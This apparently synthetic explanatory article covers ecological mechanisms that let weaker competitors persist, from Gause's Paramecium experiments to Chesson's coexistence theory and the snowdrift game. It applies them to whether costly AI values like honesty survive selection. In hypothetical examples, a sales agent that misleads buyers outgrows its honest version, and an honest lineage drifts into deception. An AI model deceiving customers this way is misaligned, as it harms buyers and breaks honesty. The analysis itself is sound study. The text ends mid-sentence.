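# Niche partitioning, frequency-dependent selection and refuges as shelter for costly traits

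## Costly traits, competitive exclusion and the meaning of shelter

Organisms compete when they use the same scarce resource, such as food, light or space. If two kinds of organism depend on the same resource and one multiplies faster, it should eventually replace the other. Yet in forests, lakes and soils, many weak competitors live beside strong ones. Ecologists explain their survival mainly in three ways. The competitors may use different resources (niche partitioning). A type may do better the rarer it becomes (negative frequency-dependent selection). Or the weaker competitor may have a refuge, a place or season in which the stronger one is absent.

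The same reasoning applies to any set of things that multiply at different rates, and some researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with little supervision. An agent may lose business because of a value it holds, such as a refusal to deceive, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether good values can compete. If ecological mechanisms keep slow-growing organisms alive without anyone intending it, they might conceivably preserve such values too.

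### Fitness, cost and the speed of selection

Fitness is the rate at which a type increases in a given environment. Bacteria increase by cell division, while AI agents increase by copying, deployment or imitation. Selection is the change in a population's make-up caused by differences in fitness among its types.

A costly trait is one whose bearer increases more slowly than an otherwise identical competitor without it. For example, some bacteria carry molecular pumps that expel antibiotics. A pump keeps the cell alive in a patient taking the drug, but in a drug-free flask it may only use up energy, so that the strain divides more slowly than the same strain without it. The competitor has to be otherwise identical because a strain with the pump might still outgrow an unrelated, slow-growing species.

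A costly value is a goal or constraint that acts as a costly trait in the agent that holds it. Suppose a company runs two versions of a sales agent, identical except that one refuses to mislead buyers even when a lie would close the sale. The refusal is a costly value if the lies go unnoticed and the company makes more copies of whichever version earns more. But if buyers catch the lies and go elsewhere, the version that refuses to lie may earn at least as much as the other, and the refusal can then persist without help.

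How quickly a cost works is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let p be the costly type's share of the population, so that its odds are p/(1 − p). If it leaves 99 copies for every 100 that its rival leaves, each generation multiplies the odds by 0.99, and the natural logarithm of the odds falls by about 0.01. Writing s for the size of the disadvantage per generation, after t generations

ln[p(t)/(1 − p(t))] = ln[p(0)/(1 − p(0))] − st.

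Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, defines the selection coefficient as the rate of change of this logarithm. It equals the difference between the two growth rates, as long as that difference does not depend on crowding or the mix of types. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses this equality to predict the selection coefficient of competing cell lines from their growth rates. Many experimenters instead divide one growth rate by the other. Chevin calculates that for cells that reproduce by splitting, this overstates selection per generation by a factor of about 1.44.

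A type that makes up half the population has odds of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. When it makes up one in a hundred, its odds are 1/99, with a natural logarithm of about −4.6. A 1% fitness disadvantage lowers the log odds by about 0.01 per generation, so the type falls from half the population to one in a hundred in about 460 generations. Its share is 27% after 100 generations and 12% after 200.

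How many years this takes depends on the length of a generation. Bacteria that divide every twenty minutes complete 460 generations in under a week. For AI, Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which they estimate takes three months to a year (*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026).

| Fewer copies per generation | Generations from one half to one in a hundred | Years, at three months each | Years, at one year each |
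|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | about 1,150 | about 4,600 |
| 1% | about 460 | about 115 | about 460 |
| 10% | about 44 | about 11 | about 44 |
| 50% | about 7 | under 2 | about 7 |

On this timescale, a 1% cost makes little difference within a human lifetime. But if an operator reviews a fleet of agents every evening and copies the best earners, the fleet would go through 460 generations in fifteen months. A percentage cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cycle it refers to.

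The faster type takes even longer to catch up if it starts out rare. If it begins with z₀ instances for every instance of the slower type, Lo and Zhao prove that the expected time until it draws level is at least ln(1/z₀) divided by the difference in growth rates. A deceptive variant that starts at one in ten thousand and grows 1% faster would need about 920 generations. Costly values that are nearly universal today could therefore last a long time under steady selection against them. They would still be declining throughout, so this delay does not count as shelter.

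The arithmetic also assumes a shared pool in which s stays constant. Chevin describes two ways s can vary. If both types level off at the same maximum density, s shrinks towards zero as the population approaches that density. If the types affect each other's growth, s changes with their proportions. If the disadvantage disappeared or became an advantage once the costly type was scarce, the decline would stop before that type was lost.

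### Competitive exclusion and the puzzle of the plankton

In competitive exclusion, one competitor eliminates another when the same thing limits both in the same way. The classic demonstration is in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), by the Soviet biologist Gause. Gause kept two single-celled animals, *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum*, in tubes holding 5 cubic centimetres of salt solution, with twenty of each species in a mixed tube. Their food was a bacterium that could not multiply in the solution, and Gause renewed it daily to keep the supply constant. Every day he also removed a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and destroyed them.

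In the simplest version of the experiment, *P. aurelia* growing alone reached a total volume of 105 units, with a growth coefficient of 1.12, and *P. caudatum* reached 64, with a coefficient of 0.79. In the mixed tubes both species increased for about five days, until there were roughly 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*. Since a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, together they ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia*, almost exactly the 105 that a tube could support.

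From then on, one species could increase only if the other declined. The daily sample removed a tenth of each population. If both had grown back equally fast, each would have replaced the tenth it lost and their proportions would have stayed the same. But *P. aurelia* grew back faster, so it replaced its loss and also took some of the food that had supported *P. caudatum*. Repeated daily, this eliminated *P. caudatum*.

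The result depends on the conditions as much as on the species. Gause reports later work with two colleagues in which *P. caudatum* multiplied faster once the medium no longer contained the food bacterium, whose waste had held it back. *P. aurelia* was still more resistant to waste products, and the likely winner depended on whether faster growth or resistance mattered more. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of the experiments, records that *P. caudatum* could also live with a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

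Hardin (1960) gave the general rule its best-known wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." The rule has three conditions: the two populations do not interbreed and occupy the same ecological niche, they live in the same territory, and one multiplies at least slightly faster than the other. Hardin adds an "axiom of inequality", which states that no two real things or processes are ever precisely equal, so in practice one population always multiplies faster.

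Hardin illustrates this with an imaginary bank that has two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to their holdings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually owns everything. By the formula above, though, if the two start with equal holdings, the share of the one earning 2% takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1%. Hardin reasons in geological time. Over shorter periods, a very small disadvantage may have no visible effect, and the conditions that made it a disadvantage may change before any effect appears.

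The principle's status as an empirical finding is open to dispute, because a believer can always attribute the coexistence of two similar species to some unnoticed difference between them. Hardin admits the circularity and compares the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test apart from the rest of mechanics. He also cites more than a decade of experiments by Thomas Park on two species of flour beetle. One species always died out, but under some conditions the surviving species varied, however carefully the experimenters controlled those conditions. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science* that August, found little justification for believing the principle as usually formulated and warned that a trite maxim could lead biologists to neglect important evidence.

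That objection is a reason not to use the principle to predict what will happen in a particular pond. An argument about costly traits needs only the safer, conditional claim that if two types share the same limiting factor and one has a lasting disadvantage, that type dies out. Hardin himself concluded that every apparent case of coexistence needs an explanation.

*The Paradox of the Plankton* (Hutchinson, 1961) describes the most famous such case. Phytoplankton are drifting, mostly microscopic organisms that live by photosynthesis. Nearly all need carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus, sulphur and various other elements, and a few need a vitamin or two. They float in water with little structure to divide it up, and in summer nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe. Simple theory allows no more species at equilibrium than there are limiting resources, and Hutchinson thought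 that strict exclusion should leave just one. But real surface waters commonly contain several abundant species and hundreds of scarce ones.

Hutchinson pointed out that the competitive exclusion principle follows mathematically from its premises, so if plankton violate it, one of those premises must be false for them. Most critics doubted the premise of equilibrium, because conditions might never stay steady long enough for exclusion to finish. Others have questioned whether the species are limited by all the same factors, or whether the stronger competitor keeps its advantage at every abundance and in every place. A costly trait might also survive where any of these premises fails.

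### Why selection may act on AI systems

This applies to AI only if AI systems multiply, vary and pass on their characteristics. Lo and Zhao, who model helpfulness that reduces an AI system's growth, argue that they do. They argue that model lineages replicate through deployment and distillation (training one model on another's outputs), vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. A lineage here means the instances and successors that share weights, training or design.

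*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formal conditions for this. Descendants must inherit substantial structure from their parents and vary among themselves, and success in deployment must raise the chance that developers copy a model or build on it. Success must also depend on how the whole model performs, which makes the fate of a single value hard to predict. A model with a scruple that puts it at a disadvantage may spread anyway because it writes better code than its rivals. The disadvantage will show only against a version that codes equally well without the scruple.

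Much of the selection pressure comes from commercial incentives. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes how models with high scores attract more use and so leave more descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that humans will, at least initially, decide which systems receive computing resources and hence which lineages grow.

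In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this the "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" scenario, where selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but considers their view of how near it is "overstated". In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders judge complex systems by outward behaviour and will miss rare failures. The disagreement matters less for costly values than it may seem, because a breeder who selects for revenue selects against any value that reduces it, even without knowing that the value is being lost.

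The biological comparison is weakest on inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a form of AI evolution in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary also notes that AI systems could improve by design, without waiting for a chance mutation. A single round of retraining might therefore remove or restore a costly value long before selection had taken full effect. The size of the costs is also largely guesswork. Lo and Zhao try values from 2% to 50% of an instance's resources per cycle and present them as illustrations, not measurements. The formula above gives about 230 generations for the lowest value and seven for the highest.

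### Shelter and deliberate protection

Shelter is any feature of the competitive situation that saves a disadvantaged type from elimination, although nobody set it up for that purpose. Deliberate protection is a rule, subsidy or reserve created to preserve a type or value. A firing range that happens to keep ploughs off a rare orchid is shelter, while a nature reserve founded for the orchid is protection. Shelter doesn't depend on sponsors having the money and will to maintain it, as a reserve does, but it can disappear without anyone noticing.

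Markets contain both shelter and protection. Hardin observed that a firm afraid of losing in open competition may offer a slightly different product, or may form a cartel or press for "fair trade" laws. Demand for the different product is shelter because buyers did not acquire their tastes to keep the firm in business, whereas a law passed for that purpose is protection.

The line between environment and protection is harder to draw for AI agents, because people do most of the selecting. A useful test is whether a feature would exist even if nobody cared about the survival of the type or value. Ordinary customers would, so they count as part of the environment, even when they prefer the costly value. A hospital that buys a scrupulously honest agent because false answers harm patients is an ordinary customer, while a foundation that pays operators to keep honest agents running so that honesty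 does not die out is providing protection. Laws against fraud are also part of the environment, because they exist for the sake of the people who would be cheated. If the fines were large enough, honesty would no longer be costly. Motives are often mixed. A developer may train honesty into every new model partly for its customers and partly on principle, and only the honesty training it would continue at a loss counts as protection.

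For each mechanism, whether the type persists is a separate question from whether its costly trait persists. Hardin noted that variants of a gene compete within a population as species do within a habitat, so exclusion can operate inside a lineage that is itself safe. Suppose a line of honest sales agents stays in business because it knows marine insurance better than any rival. If one copy learns to mislead customers slightly, sells more policies and becomes the template for the next version, the line continues but loses its honesty. A value can also outlast its lineage if developers elsewhere copy it before the lineage dies out.

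## Niche partitioning: how much disadvantage separate resources can offset

Niche partitioning shelters a weak competitor by leaving it resources that the stronger one uses less. A niche is the set of resources, conditions, places and times that a type's growth depends on, along with the type's effects on them. Two types of finch that prefer seeds of different sizes have partly separate niches even if they feed in the same field. If one is a weaker competitor, its survival depends on how much the diets differ and how much weaker it is. Ecologists can compare the two to calculate how large a disadvantage a given difference in diet can offset.

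### The invasion test

The calculation starts from an imagined situation in which one species has been reduced to a few individuals and its competitor has settled at its usual numbers. The rate at which the rare species' population then grows or shrinks is its invasion growth rate. A species with a positive rate tends to recover when a bad year makes it scarce, and two species coexist stably if each has a positive rate while the other is common. The name is a little misleading, because the test applies equally well to species that have lived together for millennia.

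*Chesson's coexistence theory*, a review by Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), describes how the test can fail. Some species cannot increase from very small numbers, perhaps because mates are hard to find, yet two such species may persist together if both start out numerous. A rare type may invade, drive down the resident and then die out because it could not live without the resident. In a community of a hundred species, removing one often makes others collapse, which leaves no settled community to test against. The test is reliable, however, for two species that simply slow each other's growth.

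### One limiting resource, then two

In the simplest case that Barabás and colleagues work through, two species compete only for nest sites. If F is the fraction of sites standing empty, a species with birth rate b and death rate m grows at the rate

bF − m,

because only offspring that find an empty site survive. Growth stops when F falls to m/b. Suppose both species have a birth rate of 1, but species A has a death rate of 0.20 and species B one of 0.25. Alone, A fills the sites until 20% are empty. B needs 25% to hold its numbers steady, so its invasion growth rate is 0.20 − 0.25, or −0.05. With B established, A's invasion growth rate is +0.05. A therefore excludes B, whichever of them arrives first.

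The American ecologist David Tilman turned this reasoning into a general rule. A species' R* (pronounced "R star") is the level of a resource at which its births just balance its deaths. When several species compete for a single resource, the one with the lowest R* excludes the others, because it keeps the resource too scarce for them. Fast growth in good conditions does not prevent exclusion. A species with a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 0.5 would increase almost twice as fast as A on empty ground, but its R* is 0.25, so it would still lose.

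The nest-site model also undermines a popular answer to the paradox of the plankton, that changing conditions slow exclusion. A's growth rate exceeds B's by 0.05 whether empty sites are scarce or plentiful, because F cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. A therefore gains on B at the same pace however much F fluctuates. Fluctuations can prevent the weaker species from being excluded only if the two species respond to them differently, as in the storage effect, where a species survives bad years on what it gained in good ones.

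A second resource can allow two competitors to coexist. Suppose alga A has the lower R* for nitrogen and alga B the lower R* for phosphorus. If A on its own runs short of phosphorus first, it leaves enough phosphorus for B to grow, provided enough nitrogen also remains. Likewise, if B on its own runs short of nitrogen first, it leaves enough nitrogen for A to grow, provided enough phosphorus remains. If both conditions hold, each species can increase when rare. Stable coexistence also requires each species to take up relatively more of the nutrient that limits its own growth, so that a rise in its numbers hurts it more than it hurts its competitor.

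Coexistence also depends on resource supply. If a lake receives so little nitrogen that both algae run short of it, the rule for one resource applies again and A excludes B. Laboratory work on plankton has largely supported Tilman's predictions. Tests on larger organisms are fewer, because it is hard to make only one resource scarce.

### Niche overlap and the fitness ratio

In the field, ecologists can rarely measure every resource that two species share. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which date from the 1920s, leave resources out and describe only how much each species slows the other's growth:

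dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

N₁ and N₂ are the population sizes of the two species, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates without crowding. Each individual of species 2 reduces the growth rate of species 1 by a proportion α₁₂ and that of its own species by a proportion α₂₂.

The invasion test takes two steps. With species 1 absent, species 2 grows until α₂₂N₂ equals 1, which means that N₂ settles at 1/α₂₂. Putting that number into the first equation, with N₁ close to zero, gives species 1 an invasion growth rate of

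r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂).

This is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. By the same steps, species 2 can invade only if α₂₁ is smaller than α₁₁. For both to invade, each species must limit itself more than it limits the other. If only one species meets this requirement, its competitor invades and excludes it. If neither does, neither can invade, and whichever starts with a large enough lead wins.

The ecologist Peter Chesson rewrote these two conditions in terms of how much the species interact and how unequal they are. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give the formulas as

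ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂) and κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁).

The first quantity, ρ, is niche overlap, the degree to which competitors limit each other as strongly as they limit themselves. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). The second, κ₁/κ₂, is the fitness ratio, which compares how well the two species are suited to the place where they compete. Multiplying ρ by κ₂/κ₁ gives back α₁₂/α₂₂, and multiplying it by κ₁/κ₂ gives α₂₁/α₁₁. Both products have to be less than 1, so the species coexist when

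ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

Chesson writes in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* that a fitter species harms a less fit one only to the extent that they overlap in resource use. At an overlap of two thirds, for example, the fitter species must be more than 1.5 times as fit to exclude the other.

Chesson warns against confusing κ with the fitness of an individual or a gene. With complete overlap, a fitness ratio of 0.9 means that species 1, when rare, shrinks at 11% of the rate at which it would grow without any crowding. The ratio does not mean that species 1 leaves 90 copies for every 100 that its rival leaves, because κ is not a rate of increase, and r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the condition.

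Suppose the two species limit themselves equally (α₁₁ = α₂₂ = 1) and species 1 is weaker, with a fitness ratio of 0.9 to species 2. At an overlap of 0.8, α₁₂ is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and α₂₁ is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Both coefficients are below 1, so the two species coexist. Setting growth to zero in both equations gives N₁ ≈ 0.31 and N₂ ≈ 0.78, so species 1 makes up about 28% of the total. At an overlap of 0.95, α₁₂ rises to about 1.06 and species 2 excludes species 1.

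| Niche overlap ρ | Fitness ratios that allow coexistence | Growth rate of species 1 when rare | Share of species 1 in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 2.00 | +0.44r₁ | 45% |
| 0.70 | 0.70 to 1.43 | +0.22r₁ | 38% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.25 | +0.11r₁ | 28% |
| 0.85 | 0.85 to 1.18 | +0.06r₁ | 19% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 to 1.05 | −0.06r₁ | none |

### What a difference in diet is worth

A model by the American ecologist Robert MacArthur, which Chesson reworked, connects these quantities to what animals eat. Suppose two foods have equal value, and each stands at level 1 when nothing eats it. Species 1 harvests the first food at a rate of 2 and the second at a rate of 1, and species 2 does the reverse. The overlap is the product of the two species' harvesting rates for each food, summed over both foods and scaled so that identical diets give 1. Here it is (2×1 + 1×2)/(2² + 1²), or 0.8.

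Fitness in this model is what a species could harvest with all foods at their full level, minus its upkeep (the intake it needs to hold its numbers steady), divided by its sensitivity to food shortage. A costly trait can enter as extra upkeep. Both species could harvest 3 units, and their sensitivities are equal because their diets mirror each other. If species 2 has an upkeep of 1.0 and species 1 carries a trait that raises its upkeep to 1.2, the fitness ratio is 1.8/2.0, or 0.9. Species 1 survives, at about 26% of the total. (The share is a little lower than in the table because the extra upkeep also reduces the number that species 1 could reach alone.)

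Species 1 could survive any upkeep below 1.4, so the difference in diet offsets a disadvantage of up to 40%. That protection shrinks quickly as the diets converge. If each species harvested its preferred food at a rate of 1.4 and the other food at a rate of 1, the overlap would be about 0.95 and species 1 could survive a disadvantage of at most about 8%. With identical diets, it could not survive any disadvantage.

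### Why equality only delays the loss

Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, divides the mechanisms that help species coexist into stabilizing and equalizing ones. A stabilizing mechanism makes each species limit itself more strongly relative to its effect on others, which helps whichever species is rare recover. Eating different foods is stabilizing. An equalizing mechanism narrows the difference in average fitness between species. A disease that weakened the stronger competitor would be equalizing if it did so regardless of how common that competitor was.

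Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine (2007), in *A niche for neutrality*, show the difference with a model of two annual plants. Let λ be the factor by which a species multiplies each year without competition. When species 1 is rare and species 2 is common, species 1 multiplies each year by

(λ₁/λ₂) × λ₂/[1 + (α₁₂/α₂₂)(λ₂ − 1)].

The first factor, λ₁/λ₂, is the fitness inequality. The second measures stabilization and equals 1 when species 2 limits both species equally. Without stabilization, the growth of the rarer species depends only on the fitness ratio, which is below 1 for one of the two species unless λ₁ and λ₂ are equal.

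Two of their parameter sets can be used to calculate the effect of equalizing without stabilization. If λ is 7.2 for the weaker plant and 12.8 for the stronger, the ratio of weaker to stronger plants falls by 44% a year, and the weaker species drops from half the population to one in a hundred in eight years. If some equalizing mechanism brings the values to 9.8 and 10.2, the same fall takes about 115 years. Someone who observed the plants for ten years might well conclude that they coexist, even though the weaker one is still heading for extinction.

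A third parameter set adds stabilization. The values of λ are 8.1 and 11.9, a much larger gap than in the 115-year case, but each plant limits the other species only 55% as strongly as it limits its own. The weaker species increases by about 16% a year when rare and persists indefinitely. Equalizing helps here, because with the same stabilization but the original values of 7.2 and 12.8, the weaker species would shrink by about 4% a year when rare. A smaller fitness gap reduces the amount of stabilization needed for coexistence, but some is still needed however small the gap becomes.

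Even perfect equality would not be enough for competing species to coexist indefinitely. Neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell set out at length in 2001, starts from that equality and treats the species as interchangeable. Jonathan Levine, one of the ecologists behind the annual-plant model, compares such species to airlines that offer the same route for the same price (UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*). No species has an advantage, but none recovers when it becomes rare, so random births and deaths eventually eliminate all but one unless new species form or arrive fast enough to replace those lost.

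### Warblers, wildflowers and sagebrush

The best-known field example of partitioning is MacArthur's 1958 study of five warbler species. The birds bred together in the spruce forests of New England, looked much alike and ate mainly insects, so they seemed to break the rule of competitive exclusion. MacArthur divided the trees into zones by height and distance from the trunk, and timed how long each species spent in each zone. Cape May warblers fed mostly among the outer shoots near the top, bay-breasted warblers further in and around the middle, and yellow-rumped warblers lower down and more widely. The species also differed in how they moved while hunting and when they nested.

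The warblers divided up the trees. But MacArthur did not remove a species or measure how fast one increased when rare, so his observations cannot show whether the differences were large enough to keep all five species there. A test has to compare outcomes with and without niche differences.

Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, made that comparison with ten annual plants on serpentine, a harsh, rocky soil, in California. The plants were all small, but their average rooting depths ranged from 50 to 169 centimetres, and the date by which half their seeds had dropped ranged from mid-April to late August. They sowed plots with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally by weight among the species. In ten control plots, they harvested all the seed each year and sowed it again in the proportions the plants had produced.

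In ten other plots, they measured how well each species germinated, survived and set seed. They used these figures to calculate how fast each species would have multiplied if every plant had limited other species exactly as much as its own. They then sowed the next year's plot in the calculated proportions. The species still differed in their roots and growing seasons, but these differences no longer affected which species became more common. The total weight of seed stayed at 15 grams per square metre in both treatments.

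After two generations, the plots without the effect of niche differences had a third less diversity on the Shannon index, which rises with the number of species and the evenness of their shares. Chance was a poor explanation, because fewer than one in 10,000 of the 100,000 simulations of ten equivalent species produced a gap that large. Without niche differences, the species' calculated growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude. One projection had the sage *Salvia columbariae* making up 99.9% of the community within 15 years, and a second method of calculation gave 29 years. In a separate test, species had higher growth rates when the ecologists made them rare.

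In Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*, Levine suggested that when deep-rooted plants become very common, they may use up the water and nutrients deep in the soil, which gives shallow-rooted plants an advantage, and that the reverse may happen when shallow-rooted plants take over. The experiment did not test this directly because it removed the effect of all niche differences at once. Levine estimated that about a tenth of his colleagues did not believe the result because using a model to eliminate every niche difference seemed too good to be true. Their doubt is reasonable because the treatment's accuracy depends on the model's equations. The faster growth of rare species is stronger evidence because it did not depend on calculated sowing rates.

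Perennial plants live too long for such an experiment. Adler, Ellner and Levine (2010), in *Coexistence of perennial plants*, instead used long-term records of four species in sagebrush steppe, the dry shrubland of the western United States, to model how each recruits, grows and survives. With niche differences in place, all four had positive invasion growth rates, and three persisted indefinitely in simulations that included random variation. When the ecologists removed the stabilizing effect of those differences from the model, three species had negative invasion growth rates and died out, but the dominant grass took 300 to 400 years to exclude them.

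The delay indicates that the species were close in fitness. A type that fell from half the population to 1% over 350 years would have a disadvantage of only about 1.3% a year. Niche differences in the sagebrush were far stronger than needed to offset such small disadvantages, while those in the California plots were counteracting large differences in fitness. The amount of disadvantage that niche partitioning offsets therefore varies greatly between communities and can't be inferred from the number of species present.

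*Weak interspecific interactions in a sagebrush steppe* later tested the sagebrush model by removing either all the perennial grasses or the dominant shrub, then comparing the remaining plants' responses with the model's predictions. The model did not underestimate the effect of competition on survival or recruitment, but two of the grasses grew more than predicted, so it had somewhat underestimated how much competition limited their growth. The study still judged competition between the species to be weak, as its title indicates.

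### When separate resources give no shelter

A specialist is safe only if its competitors cannot harvest every food well. In the model with two foods, a specialist that harvests them at rates of 2 and 1 dies out when it competes with a generalist that harvests both at a rate of 2, if each has an upkeep of 1. The generalist eats both foods down to a quarter of their full level, and at that level the specialist takes in 0.75, which is less than its upkeep. The specialist's diet still differs from the generalist's, but it harvests neither food better.

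The result changes if being able to eat both foods lowers the generalist's rate on each, say to 1.4. The generalist then leaves both foods at about 36% of their full level, at which the specialist takes in 1.07 and increases. When the specialist is common, it leaves much of the second food uneaten, so the generalist can also increase and both persist. Partitioning therefore depends on a trade-off, in which being better at using one resource means being worse at using another.

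A niche may also be too small to support a species. Suppose a species eats only a food that no other species eats, so its overlap with every competitor is zero. If it harvests that food at a rate of 2 and has an upkeep of 1.2, the food's level before any harvesting must exceed 0.6. At 0.5, the species would starve even without competitors. A costly trait makes this more likely because it raises the minimum food supply its bearer needs.

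A niche that can feed only a few dozen animals is also precarious because a run of bad luck can kill them all, even if they increase on average. But chance can also help a costly trait. Song and colleagues note that a selective advantage smaller than one divided by the effective size of the community is practically indistinguishable from none. Among 100 individuals, a disadvantage of less than 1% would therefore hardly affect which type survived, though luck might still eliminate either.

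Finally, a separate niche does not protect a species from a newcomer with the same needs. In the earlier example, species 1 had a costly trait and an upkeep of 1.2, and it survived beside species 2 because their diets differed. A newcomer with exactly the same diet as species 1, but without the costly trait, might have an upkeep of only 1.0. At the existing food levels, both would take in 1.2. That is just enough to sustain species 1, but it leaves the newcomer 0.2 to spare, so the newcomer increases until it has replaced species 1.

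### Why overlap and fitness are hard to separate

Song and colleagues argue that changing a species' overlap with its competitors almost always changes its fitness too, although Chesson's condition can suggest that the two vary independently. In MacArthur's model, the harvesting rates that determine ρ also enter into κ. If a struggling bird species switches to unusual seeds, the reduced overlap with its competitors can help it survive, but it may also find less to eat.

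They illustrate this with a range of resources that are most plentiful in the middle and scarcer towards both ends. Each species has a preferred point on the range and harvests less the further a resource lies from it. Their formulas can be applied to a case where the spread of each species' diet is one unit, the spread of the resources is two, and both species start with the same preferred point, one unit from the middle. If species 1 moves 0.4 units further out, overlap falls to 0.96, but the fitness ratio falls further, to 0.91, so species 2 excludes it. Species 1 survives only if it moves more than about 1.33 units. At 1.5 units, the fitness ratio is 0.59, just above the limit set by the overlap of 0.57.

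The reason is mathematical and applies well beyond this example. Overlap is greatest when two species are identical, and a smooth curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a small difference between the species barely reduces their overlap. Halving that difference quarters the reduction in overlap but only halves the change in the fitness ratio. For small enough differences, the loss of fitness therefore outweighs the gain from reduced overlap. The exception is a difference that leaves the two species equally fit, for instance if their preferences lie at equal distances on either side of the middle. In general, competitors with slightly different niches fare much like competitors with identical niches and unequal fitness, so a slight niche difference does not protect a trait that lowers fitness.

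Barabás and colleagues make a similar criticism of the version of the theory for many species. In that version, stabilization is the average of the species' invasion growth rates, each scaled for the species' sensitivity to competition, and a species' competitive advantage is its distance from that average. A pair of species with scaled rates of 10 and 10 and a pair with rates of 21 and −1 both average 10, but only the first pair coexists. Competitive advantage is also not a fixed property of an organism, because it changes with the set of competitors. Barabás and colleagues compare both quantities to a country's gross domestic product and its Gini coefficient, which summarise the distribution of wealth without explaining it.

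They also show that the rule about self-limitation is unreliable for more than two species. In one of their examples, three species are evenly spaced along a range of traits, none has a competitive advantage, and each limits itself more than it limits either of the others. The middle species can still exclude either neighbour alone, but it cannot invade once both are established, because it then competes with both. All three species have negative invasion growth rates. A costly type with several competitors may therefore fail even if it could persist alongside most of them individually.

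Despite this criticism, Chesson's condition remains valid for two species in the Lotka–Volterra equations. Song and colleagues confirm that it holds if and only if both invasion growth rates are positive, so the shares and limits calculated above are still correct. The criticism concerns what happens when a trait changes. A new diet that reduces overlap can also affect fitness, so the only safe way to tell whether it will save a species is to recalculate the invasion growth rate with both effects included.

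## Negative frequency dependence: when being rare is an advantage

Niche partitioning helps a rare species because few competitors use the resources it depends on most. Rarity can also be an advantage when two types need exactly the same resources. Some orchids offer no nectar and produce either yellow or purple flowers. An insect that finds several yellow flowers empty starts to avoid yellow, so the more common colour loses more visits. *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution* (Christie and McNickle, 2023) cites an experiment in which each colour's fitness fell as researchers made it more common. This pattern, in which a type's fitness falls as its share of the population rises, is called negative frequency dependence.

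### Where two fitness lines cross

When growth rate is plotted against type A's share of the population, A's line slopes downwards if A grows faster when rare. Its rival B is rare where A is common, so if B also benefits from rarity, B's line slopes upwards. If the lines cross where A makes up 30% of the population, A grows faster than B below that share and more slowly above it. The mixture is therefore stable, because A's share moves back towards 30% after any departure.

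Negative frequency dependence can maintain two types only if the lines plotting their fitness against frequency cross. Christie and McNickle point out that if one type has the higher fitness at every frequency, it excludes the other even if both do better when rare.

A costly trait lowers its bearer's growth rate. Suppose A's growth rate exceeds B's by 0.03 − 0.10p per generation, where p is A's share of the population. A gains 3% a generation on B when it is very rare, breaks even at a share of 30% and loses 2% a generation at 50%. If A then acquires a trait that costs it 1% at every share, the difference becomes 0.02 − 0.10p and A settles at 20%. With a cost of 2% it settles at 10%, and with a cost of 3% or more it dies out. A therefore persists only if the trait costs less than the advantage A would have without it when very rare.

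Under positive frequency dependence, a type's fitness rises with its share. If A's advantage were −0.03 + 0.10p, the lines would still cross at 30%, but this would be a tipping point, with A dying out if it started below 30% and taking over if it started above. A costly trait that was already common might last, but nothing would help it recover if it became rare.

Warning colours are the usual example of rarity being a disadvantage. Birds learn to avoid the bright patterns of foul-tasting insects, and they learn common patterns sooner than rare ones, so an insect with a rare pattern is in more danger. *Diversity in warning coloration*, a review, describes an exception in the wood tiger moth, whose yellow and white males both occur across Europe. The locally common colour does not always survive better, and in one study yellow males did best where tits dominated the bird community.

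### The snowdrift game

The standard model of a costly behaviour that benefits from rarity is the snowdrift game. A snowdrift blocks the road for two drivers. Clearing it is worth b to each of them and takes effort c, which is less than b. If both shovel, they share the work and each gains b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gains b − c and the other gains b. If neither shovels, both gain nothing. Game theorists call a driver who shovels a cooperator and one who does not a cheater. For b = 1 and c = 0.4, two cooperators gain 0.8 each, a cooperator who meets a cheater gains 0.6 while the cheater gains 1, and two cheaters gain 0.

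| | Other driver shovels | Other driver does not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver shovels | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Driver does not shovel | 1.0 | 0 |

Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. Now suppose that members of a large population meet in random pairs, and let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator's average gain is

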